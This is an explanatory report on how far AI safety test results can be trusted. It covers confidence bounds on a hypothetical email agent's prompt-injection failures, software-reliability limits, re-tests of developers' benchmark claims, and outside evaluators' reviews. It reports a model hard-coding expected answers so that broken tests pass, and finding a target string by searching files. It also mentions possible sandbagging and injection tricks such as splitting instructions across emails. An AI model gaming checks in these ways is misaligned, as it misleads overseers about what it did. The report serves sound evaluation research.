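For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

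For 400 clean trials, both versions give 0.75%. This is an upper bound on the agent's failure rate at this level of confidence, and the test can't exclude any lower rate, including zero. If the agent received 10,000 hostile emails like those in the test each day, a rate of 0.75% would mean about 75 failures a day. A customer who gets ten such emails a day would see a failure about every 13 days at that rate.

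A buyer mainly worried about one of the ten categories has only 40 relevant trials, and the bound for that category is 7.2%. Being 95% confident in all ten category bounds at once requires a stricter standard for each, which raises each bound to 12.4%.

The 400 emails may also contain far fewer than 400 independent tests. Perhaps the vendor's engineers wrote 20 templates and had a language model paraphrase each one 20 times. If all paraphrases of a template succeed or fail together, the vendor has effectively run 20 trials, and the bound is 13.9%. With two templates per category, the bound for each category is 78%, so the result provides almost no evidence about any one category.

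| What counts as one trial | Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Possible failures per 10,000 similar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each email | 400 | 0.75% | 75 |
| Each email in one category | 40 | 7.2% | 720 |
| Each template | 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| Each template in one category | 2 | 78% | 7,800 |

Real paraphrases would probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully linked. A clean result can't show where they fall because it contains no failures to compare, so the buyer has to ask how the vendor wrote the attacks.

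The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the number of trials. Srivastava calculates that showing a failure rate below 0.10 takes 29 clean trials, below 0.01 takes 299, and below 0.001 takes 2,995. Each tenfold improvement in the claim costs about ten times as many tests. In his refund example, the bound is 11.3% for the 25 clean attempts, just over the 10% threshold, and 4.9% for the 60. (Some analysts use a two-sided interval, which gives 6.0% for 60 clean trials. Both are "95%" figures, so a careful report states which one it uses.)

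A test run with a few failures can support a stronger safety claim than a shorter run with none. If 3 of 400 independent attack trials succeed, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1.9%, which is lower than the bound from 40 trials with no successes.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and randomly sampled from the conditions of use, that the system stays the same, and that the scoring is correct. The template example showed what happens when tests are not independent. Sending one email 400 times would be an even clearer case, because it would measure only how reliably the agent handles that email.

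A random sample is hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Engineers made up the email vendor's attacks, so they aren't a sample from any environment. Even if the attacks within each category were representative, the 0.75% bound would apply only to customers who receive equal numbers of attacks from all ten categories. For a customer whose attackers all use one category, the bound would be 7.2%.

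A system can change during testing. Suppose the vendor ran its 400 attacks in March, saw 30 succeed, trained the agent to refuse those 30, and ran all 400 again in April without a failure. The April result mainly shows that the agent has learned to refuse those attacks, and the vendor needs new attacks to find out whether it has learned anything more general. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. The bound also stops applying if the model or the agent's permissions change after release.

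Scoring errors matter more than their size suggests because they usually aren't random. A script that checks whether the agent forwarded a message to an outside address will miss every attack that gets the agent to paste the same text into a reply, so 400 clean scores provide no evidence about that kind of leak. If the script instead missed one successful attack in five at random, the bound would rise only from 0.75% to 0.93%.

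### Average rates and chosen attacks

Random sampling is least realistic when somebody deliberately chooses the inputs. Suppose the agent obeys hostile instructions only if they arrive in a calendar invitation written in Welsh, and one attack in 10,000 takes this form, so the average failure rate is 0.01%. An attacker who discovers the weakness will send only Welsh calendar invitations and will succeed nearly every time. A test could estimate the average correctly without revealing this danger to the customer.

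Attackers who know nothing about the agent can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.75% chance of success, an attacker has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 400. A failure rate that would be tolerable for accidents may therefore be too high when someone is attacking the agent, especially if attempts are free.

Srivastava treats deliberate misuse separately from ordinary failure for a similar reason. Whether people decide to attack depends on the system and its defences, so a test result holds only for the version tested and the effort the testers made. It would be more honest to report, for example, that three experienced testers who knew how the defences worked spent two weeks on the agent and found no way in. This is useful evidence, but no formula converts it into a failure rate for all attackers.

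An average failure rate also doesn't show how severe the failures are. An agent that reveals the time of a meeting in one attack out of 1,000 has the same failure rate as one that hands over the whole mailbox equally often. Srivastava therefore distinguishes the expected loss, which is an average, from the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. He requires at least one such scenario for every serious harm, and doesn't accept a low average in its place. For the email agent, the scenario might be that an attacker finds one message that works and sends it to every customer on the same night, which would leave the vendor little time to react.

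### Failing to find an ability

Developers also cite a model's failures in testing as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, such as writing software that breaks into a network. One success on a realistic test network shows that the model has the ability, provided the testers confirm that they didn't help and that the solution wasn't in its training data. Failures are weaker evidence, because a model that fails 100 times with one set of prompts, tools and time limit might still succeed with another.

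Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Repeating a weak attempt is a poor substitute for it. Suppose testers run 2,995 attempts with a clumsy prompt and see no success. They can conclude that the success rate *with that prompt* is probably below 0.1%. But a better prompt, a search tool or some extra training would make a different configured system, and they have learned very little about that one. The gap between the test and real use also tends to grow after release, because users keep finding better ways to work with the model.

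Testers can make a negative result more convincing by showing that their method can find such abilities. For example, they might apply it to a model known to have a similar skill and see whether the skill appears. Switching off the email agent's defences serves the same purpose, which is to check that the test could have come out the other way. The method could still miss an ability if the model being tested has a hidden reason to underperform.

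### From a score to a concept

Even a test with a perfect sample and perfect scoring measures only what it asks. GPQA, the science benchmark in Stanford HAI's brief, has 448 graduate-level questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. The brief takes three claims that people might base on a high score, each broader than the one before, and asks five questions about them:

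- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with an established standard?
- Construct validity: does it measure the intended concept?
- External validity: do the results carry over to other settings?
- Consequential validity: does the evaluation consider what happens when people interpret and use the score?

A high GPQA score mostly supports the narrow claim that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because experts selected the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level assessments. The broader claim that the model can answer such questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering, and its multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis. The score largely fails to support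 the broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning ability. That claim would require evidence from many types of reasoning, comparisons with other reasoning tests, and good results on tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles. The brief describes its ratings as subjective, so other reviewers might rate the support for each claim a little differently.

The email vendor's claims widen in the same way. "The agent withstood these 400 emails" only reports the result. "The agent withstands hostile emails in these ten categories" is broader, and supporting it requires test emails that represent each category well. "The agent is secure" also covers stolen passwords, badly protected servers and dishonest employees, and testing more hostile emails would provide no evidence about these.

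Low scores can be misread in the same way. A model that does poorly on a biology quiz might still be able to help someone build a biological weapon. The quiz may test whether the model remembers facts that anyone can look up, while the person might need advice on why an experiment keeps failing. The low score would then be accurate but only weak evidence for a developer's claim that the model can't help.

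### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

For most products, a vendor could respond to all this by testing more. Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have studied the limits of this approach. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

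In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to demonstrate very low failure rates by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. That is over 1.1 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. At the time, such systems were so expensive that tests could rarely use more than ten copies.

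Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain are harder to find, and removing them improves the system less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

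Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testing the assumption of independence requires waiting for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Researchers have been able to check the assumption in less reliable programs, where it has usually been wrong. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle.

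When AI developers use one model to check another, the share of errors that both miss depends on how their errors are related. Suppose a filter misses 10% of hostile emails and a second check misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 2% of hostile emails get past both. If nobody has shown that they are independent, Srivastava uses a bound that assumes nothing about how the errors are related, which gives a range of 0 to 10%. Two models trained on much the same text may well miss the same emails.

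Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and that engineers can test much faster than they run in use. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take 1.32 years. With one input a month, it would take 16 days. They don't pursue this case because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to language models, because a vendor can run thousands of copies of an email agent at once. To show at 95% confidence that an agent facing 10,000 hostile emails a day fails no more than once a year on average, the vendor would need about 11 million clean trials. The vendor might be able to afford the computing, but it would be far harder to write 11 million hostile emails that aren't variations on a few ideas and to score all the trials correctly.

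In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited an argument they had made some twenty years earlier. Cheaper computers had since made very long tests feasible, so doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and scoring were trustworthy. They thought their basic message still held. Some requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system a hundred times more reliable than Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had required 20 years earlier.

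### What other evidence can add

Test results are rarely the only evidence, because people usually know something about how a system works and who built it. A statistician can combine this knowledge with the test results by starting from a prior belief and updating it. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this Bayesian method and use it to show how much the final confidence depends on that prior. An observer who starts with no information and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000. By the same reasoning, the email agent, having withstood 400 attacks, has about a 50% chance of withstanding the next 400 and only about a 4% chance of withstanding the next 10,000.

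A strong prior belief improves these odds, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a safeguard has no flaw. If the only likely flaw would show up in 1% of attacks, 400 attacks without a failure raise her confidence to 99.8%. If it would show up in one attack out of 10,000, the same result raises her confidence to just 90.4%. She has to justify almost all of her confidence that there are no such rare flaws by means other than this test.

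A developer's track record can justify some confidence in a new system, though less than people tend to think. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer who knows only that all ten systems built with a company's method met their reliability target should put the chance that the eleventh misses it at about 8%. This estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects. Mathematical proof can give much stronger support, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. Combining good tests with a good record justifies more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain was still far too small for the strictest requirements.

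Design evidence may be most useful for reducing what the tests have to show. If the email agent can send messages only to addresses on a customer's approved list, and ordinary software outside the model enforces this, then the claim "the agent never sends mail to an unapproved address" depends on a short piece of code rather than on how the model responds to every possible email. A reviewer can read that code, and a tester can attack it directly. The buyer no longer has to trust an estimate of the model's behaviour for this harm, although the model may still be fooled and could still send the wrong file to an approved address.

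Engineers disagree about how pessimistic to be about measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, although doing so probably isn't practical in every case. He worries that standards will therefore leave it out, and that developers who only follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can set an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, but says that in practice this limit isn't low enough for systems like avionics. Littlewood and Strigini deny setting a fixed numerical limit, though some readers assumed they had. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence that people can collect about it and how much testing is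 feasible.

When a requirement is beyond that limit, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: deploy the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, don't deploy it, or set a weaker requirement. The last is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they would rather people made it openly than stretched the technical evidence to avoid it. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini asked what regulators, insurers and users should do, given that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as the rules require "are so often wrong".

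## Do developers' own results hold up when others check them?

Outsiders have re-tested only a small share of the results that AI developers publish. Some of the best-known re-tests gave very different numbers, often because the two sides tested the model differently.

### How much can outsiders check?

Many claims come with too little information for anyone to check them. In *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, on the sharing site Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated,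 and the rest fell in between. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

These grades describe how well a document supports a claim, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, which is about as wide as it would be if all 412 claims were independent. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and claims in the same document probably tend to be similarly well supported, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

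*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, also at ICML 2026) examined 61 claims by 12 model creators and found that a reader could validate just 21% of them using only the information released with each claim. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran it.

EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI evaluation, assembled a much larger collection. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Developers and outsiders had both reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For those pairs, the developers'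 entries gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all the pairs. Most results in the collection come from outsiders, and hardly anyone has checked those either. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks (where a model carries out tasks with tools) and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure may be misleading, because the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and would miss weapons tests that a developer runs in private. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* advises officials to treat a developer's safety score as a claim, "not an audited fact".

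An earlier EvalEval project, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared how much detail developers and third parties give about their evaluations. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for evaluations of seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, and scored each from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

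Part of that gap comes from the method. The researchers found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of these impacts, so the papers could hardly score 0, whereas a developer scored 0 for every impact its report left out. The scores also measure only how much a report discloses, so a bad evaluation can score well if it is reported in detail. Interviews with developers partly explain the omissions. One said companies often run these evaluations only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics, or are required by regulation. Third parties can't supply everything that developers leave out, because only the developer knows some of it, such as how much it paid the people who labelled its training data.

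### How a low score becomes a safety claim

Many re-tests measure a model's capabilities, such as how well it writes software. These results matter for safety because developers often argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If a faulty test makes the model look weaker than it is, the developer may leave out safeguards the model needs.

Anthropic used this argument in the 2025 system card (a long model card) for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One worry was that a model might automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, or otherwise speed up AI development so much that security risks became harder to track and control. Anthropic considered this ruled out if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On 42 hard programming problems, the model succeeded 23% of the time, below the 50% threshold.

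Another result was much closer to the threshold, which was success in 20% of trials. The model had to write a program that removes near-duplicates from a file, and it succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%. Anthropic described this as below the threshold "but close to it". With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, so this test alone couldn't rule out that the model was over the threshold.

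A low score can also stop further testing. Anthropic gave the same model hacking challenges, and it solved 13 of 23 easy ones and 4 of 13 medium ones. Anthropic didn't run the hardest challenges because the model had not had wide success on the medium ones. If a poor setup had held the model back there, it would also have kept Anthropic from learning what the model could do on the hardest challenges.

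Even an accurate score needs an argument to connect it to safety. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) writes that companies usually leave this argument out. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3, which did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not crossed its threshold for helping novices create known biological threats, though it said its models were "on the cusp". Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it.

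### When better elicitation raises the score

Stein-Perlman also gives three examples of developers whose tests did not show all that a model could do. The first concerns RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24.

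According to Stein-Perlman, the previous model, informally known as Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests but had scored 0.51 on the same tasks in METR's. The gap between the two results was about ten times the improvement from that model to the next.

Anthropic warned in the system card that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences". It said it aimed to reduce these differences but didn't say what they were. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse but says there may be a good reason.

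METR may also have counted attempts differently. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR used a "best-of-k" method, which counts only the best of a model's several attempts. If it did the same with Sonnet 3.6, some of the gap would come from this rule and not from better prompts or tools. Neither score reached the level of a human expert, so the higher one doesn't overturn Anthropic's conclusion, but it leaves much less room for error than a score of 0.21 would.

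Stein-Perlman's second example shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. In this case the developer corrected its own figure. The size of the change is less surprising than it looks. If a model succeeds in 15% of single attempts, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent ones. (DeepMind's score needn't be a success rate, so this is only an illustration.)

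Whether to count a success in any of several attempts or the average success rate per attempt depends on the danger. Stein-Perlman argues for allowing several attempts, because in real use people can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. This seems right for writing code, where a user can run each version and keep the one that works, but less so for breaking into a closely watched network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Yet in Anthropic's 2025 system card, the more generous rule applied to hacking. A hacking challenge usually counted as solved if one of 30 attempts worked, while the score for the 42 programming problems was an average over 20 attempts.

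In the third example, outsiders re-tested a developer's negative result. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) tested how well language models could exploit software flaws, among other security risks. Meta concluded that models needed further work to become proficient at this. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google's Project Zero, were exploring whether a language model could work through a problem as a human security researcher does. In their re-test, they let the model reason step by step and use tools. Stein-Perlman reports that its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

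Stein-Perlman doesn't think the re-test showed that the model was dangerous. It did refute Meta's reasoning that low scores on these tests ruled out dangerous abilities. It also affected more than Meta's products, because *CYBERSECEVAL 2* had tested models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

A few months later, Meta released a new version of the tests, *CyberSecEval 3*. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) added tests of autonomous hacking and ran the suite on Meta's Llama 3 models. They listed the lack of step-by-step reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the earlier method.

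Models have since improved so much that the original conclusion is out of date. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026) called the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to develop such attacks a "step-change" over earlier models. The model could turn flaws into working attacks and combine these into complete chains, which Anthropic gave as one of its main reasons for not releasing it generally. This is also a developer's account of its own model, but it reports a danger.

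Weak testing also made several published defences against hostile prompts look more effective than they were. The defences stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests, but failed when independent testers designed attacks specifically for them.

### When the configuration differs

Two honest teams can get different scores because they tested differently configured systems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%.

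Epoch said the difference in scores might have arisen because OpenAI used more computing time per problem, better software around the model, or a different set of problems. OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. OpenAI staff said the released model differed somewhat from the December one because the company had tuned it for everyday use and speed. OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower score, for a more modest setup, that roughly matched Epoch's.

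Neither organisation necessarily made a mistake, but anyone who bought access to o3 expecting it to solve a quarter of such problems would have been disappointed. OpenAI's higher figure would have been the more cautious basis for a safety claim, because it was closer to the most the model could do with ample resources.

(Both scores also came from a test with faults of its own. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.)

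ARC Prize, a foundation that tests general problem-solving, reported an even wider gap in September 2026. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing a model's context (the text available to it). A harness is the software that passes the model its inputs, carries out its actions and manages which parts of its earlier work remain available to it.

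ARC Prize verified both scores on the same day, so the tester's independence can't explain the difference between them. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores.

A standard harness is useful for comparing models, because without one nobody can tell whether a model is better or just has better software around it. But a safety assessor wants to know what people can do with the model available to them. If customers can use OpenAI's context features, 99.9% is the relevant score, and the standard harness badly understates what the model can do. A developer could therefore report a fair, independently verified result that still understates the danger.

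The email vendor could make the same mistake. Suppose it ran its 400 attacks on an agent that forgets each message after answering it, but sells an agent that remembers the whole correspondence. A consultant who repeats the test on the first agent will also count zero successes. Neither will have tried an attack that hides its instructions across two emails, half in each.

### When the scoring decides

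People sometimes agree on what a model did but disagree on whether it should count as a success. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's runs, and said that the figures were not robust.

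A hypothetical example shows how scoring can have this effect. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It completes three properly, passes three more by exploiting a loophole in the automatic scorer, and fails four. If the loophole runs count as successes, the model succeeds 60% of the time, and its horizon is longer than eight hours. If they count as failures, it succeeds 30% of the time, and its horizon is shorter. If the testers exclude those runs, it succeeds in three of seven, or 43%.

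None of these rules is obviously right. When a model exploits a loophole, the result doesn't show whether it can do the task, and finding the loophole may have taken considerable skill.

Models do exploit such loopholes. Anthropic challenged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to break into a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. The model couldn't make its attack work, so it searched the computer and found the text in an ordinary file. An automatic scorer that checks only for the right text would record a successful break-in.

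In another evaluation, the model had to speed up a program that trains AI models. It reached a legitimate sevenfold speed-up, compared with fourfold for a human expert. Its further changes then broke some of the tests, so it wrote the expected answers directly into the program. This final version passed the tests but ran more slowly than the earlier one. Anthropic described both incidents in its system card, with extracts from the model's transcripts. An outsider who sees only the final scores can't know that anything unusual happened.

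### When the test itself is broken

A score can be reproducible and still wrong if every team runs the same faulty test. Suppose the email vendor's test server has a spam filter that deletes all 400 hostile emails before the agent sees them. The vendor counts zero successful attacks, and so does the consultant when she repeats the test on the same server. Anyone else who repeats it there will also count zero, even though the agent has not been tested against a single hostile email.

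A less extreme case is SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely quoted tests of programming ability. It consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from public software projects. The model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests show whether it works. The test is called "Verified" because human reviewers had screened the tasks to remove unfair ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Of the 138 tasks examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder alternative, in 2026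 and found broken tasks there too.

SWE-bench Verified has two faults that distort scores in opposite directions. Faulty checks make a model look weaker than it is, while problems with published fixes can make it look stronger, because those fixes may be in its training data. Nobody can correct a score without knowing how much each fault contributed. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since another team would use the same checks on a model with the same training data.

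Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that it considered valid and that would take a person more than an hour. OpenAI chose the 138 problems in its audit by how often models failed them, so the audit doesn't show how many of Anthropic's 42 had faulty checks. If the share were the same, about 25 would have checks that reject correct solutions, leaving 17 sound problems. A flawless programmer whose solutions failed all the faulty checks would then score about 40%, below the 50% threshold that was supposed to warn of danger.

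Anthropic could not have noticed this from a low score alone. It would have needed to check some of the rejected solutions by hand, as OpenAI's auditors later did.

### When outside checks agree

Reuel and colleagues compared results in the EvalEval collection and counted two as divergent if they differed by more than 5%. Of the model and benchmark pairs that more than one party had reported, only 7.2% diverged. In a narrower group, where different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 (52%) diverged.

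Some of these groups may compare two outsiders' results rather than a developer's with an outsider's. The 5% threshold also doesn't allow for chance, so two careful runs of a small test could easily differ by more than that. Still, results within the threshold were common even in the less favourable group.

A developer's conclusion can also be right when its evidence is inadequate. According to Stein-Perlman, the models in Meta's cyber tests did lack dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's scores understated their abilities far too much to show it. Outside testers sometimes reach reassuring results too. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 without its developer's involvement, using a copy hosted by another company, and found no significant evidence of autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models.

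Other checks examine the argument without repeating the tests. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still criticizes the argument, citing research that shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had relied on. It also argues that Anthropic missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

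Such a review can reveal a gap in the reasoning that repeating the tests would not, but it can't catch an error in the tests unless the reviewers can examine those too. Its outcome also can't be expressed as a second score to compare with Anthropic's.

### Why there is no overall error rate

These cases can't establish how often developers' results fail when others check them, because they aren't a random sample. Stein-Perlman describes his three examples of poor elicitation as "cherry-picked" and says that companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. Outsiders tend to re-test results that are famous or look suspicious, and re-tests that confirm the original number are less interesting to publish. On the other hand, the worst results may be those that nobody can re-test because the developer has published so little about them.

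The rate of divergence in the EvalEval collection depends heavily on which cases are examined. The same researchers, using the same threshold, found divergence in 7.2% of one group and 52% of another. Neither rate is strong evidence about the 98.2% of pairs that only one party has reported.

When an outside team's score differs from the developer's, either team may have made an error, or both scores may be right for different configurations. Counting every difference as a developer's error would therefore overstate the problem. Matching scores can also mislead, since everyone could get the same misleading score on a test like SWE-bench Verified.

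A better estimate would need a random sample of claims, chosen before anyone knew the re-test results, and developers would have to give testers enough access to check every claim in it. The testers would have to publish every result, including the unremarkable ones. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, which could be hard. For example, OpenAI's 25% figure for o3 may have been accurate for the model and setup that OpenAI tested, but it was far too high for the version that customers received.

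## What do outside evaluators verify, and how independent are they?

In 2026, several AI developers let outsiders examine unreleased models, confidential documents and the records of a serious incident. People use the term "external verification" for four different activities. An outside consultant checking the email agent could attack it with her own messages, repeat the vendor's 400 attacks, review the vendor's reasons for calling it secure, or investigate why it sent a customer's invoices to a stranger. She would need different access for each activity and learn different things from it.

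### Four activities under one name

The most familiar thing outside evaluators do is run their own tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, listed outside testers of leading models and what they looked for. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, tested whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and how well the safeguards held. Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive actions. METR looked at whether a model could automate AI research, commit sabotage, or copy itself and keep running without human control.

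METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each evaluation to show whether the developer took part. The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, was a partnership, and METR did the work before OpenAI deployed the model. That evaluation produced the three time horizons that METR did not consider robust. A customer who knows only that METR "evaluated the model before release" might well assume that the model passed some test.

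To re-run a developer's tests, an evaluator needs access to them and often to the software around them. Developers can also re-run an evaluator's tests. Anthropic repeated METR's tasks with Sonnet 3.6 and got a much lower score than METR did. A re-run can expose a difference like this, but explaining it requires comparing the two setups.

Re-running tests also helps little when the developer's argument no longer depends on them. An evaluator can then review the documents and reasoning instead. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, with five passages that the public version left out, and answered more than two dozen questions.

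The last activity is investigating an incident, which means tracing the causes of something that went wrong. Some projects combine several of the four activities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour, according to The Decoder.

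### A risk report, checked claim by claim

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows in unusual detail what a reviewer can check. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research depended on the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do this couldn't automate AI research, which it treated as an early warning for other dangerous fields. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

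According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement with a small METR team. The team asked Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel and sent Anthropic the final text of the review on 27 April.

The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that even if everyone chose it, the risk could be anywhere between 0% and 50%.

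Five of the 16 participants did not at first say that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met it. Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from corresponding with Anthropic that one of the five had never answered the question directly. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one hadn't said.

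METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers. The title included the safety level at stake, and according to the introduction, Anthropic would use the answers to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

| What Anthropic stated | What METR could examine | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
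| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields | The survey questions, examples of the model's mistakes, METR's own tests | Agrees, but finds significant problems in the reasoning |
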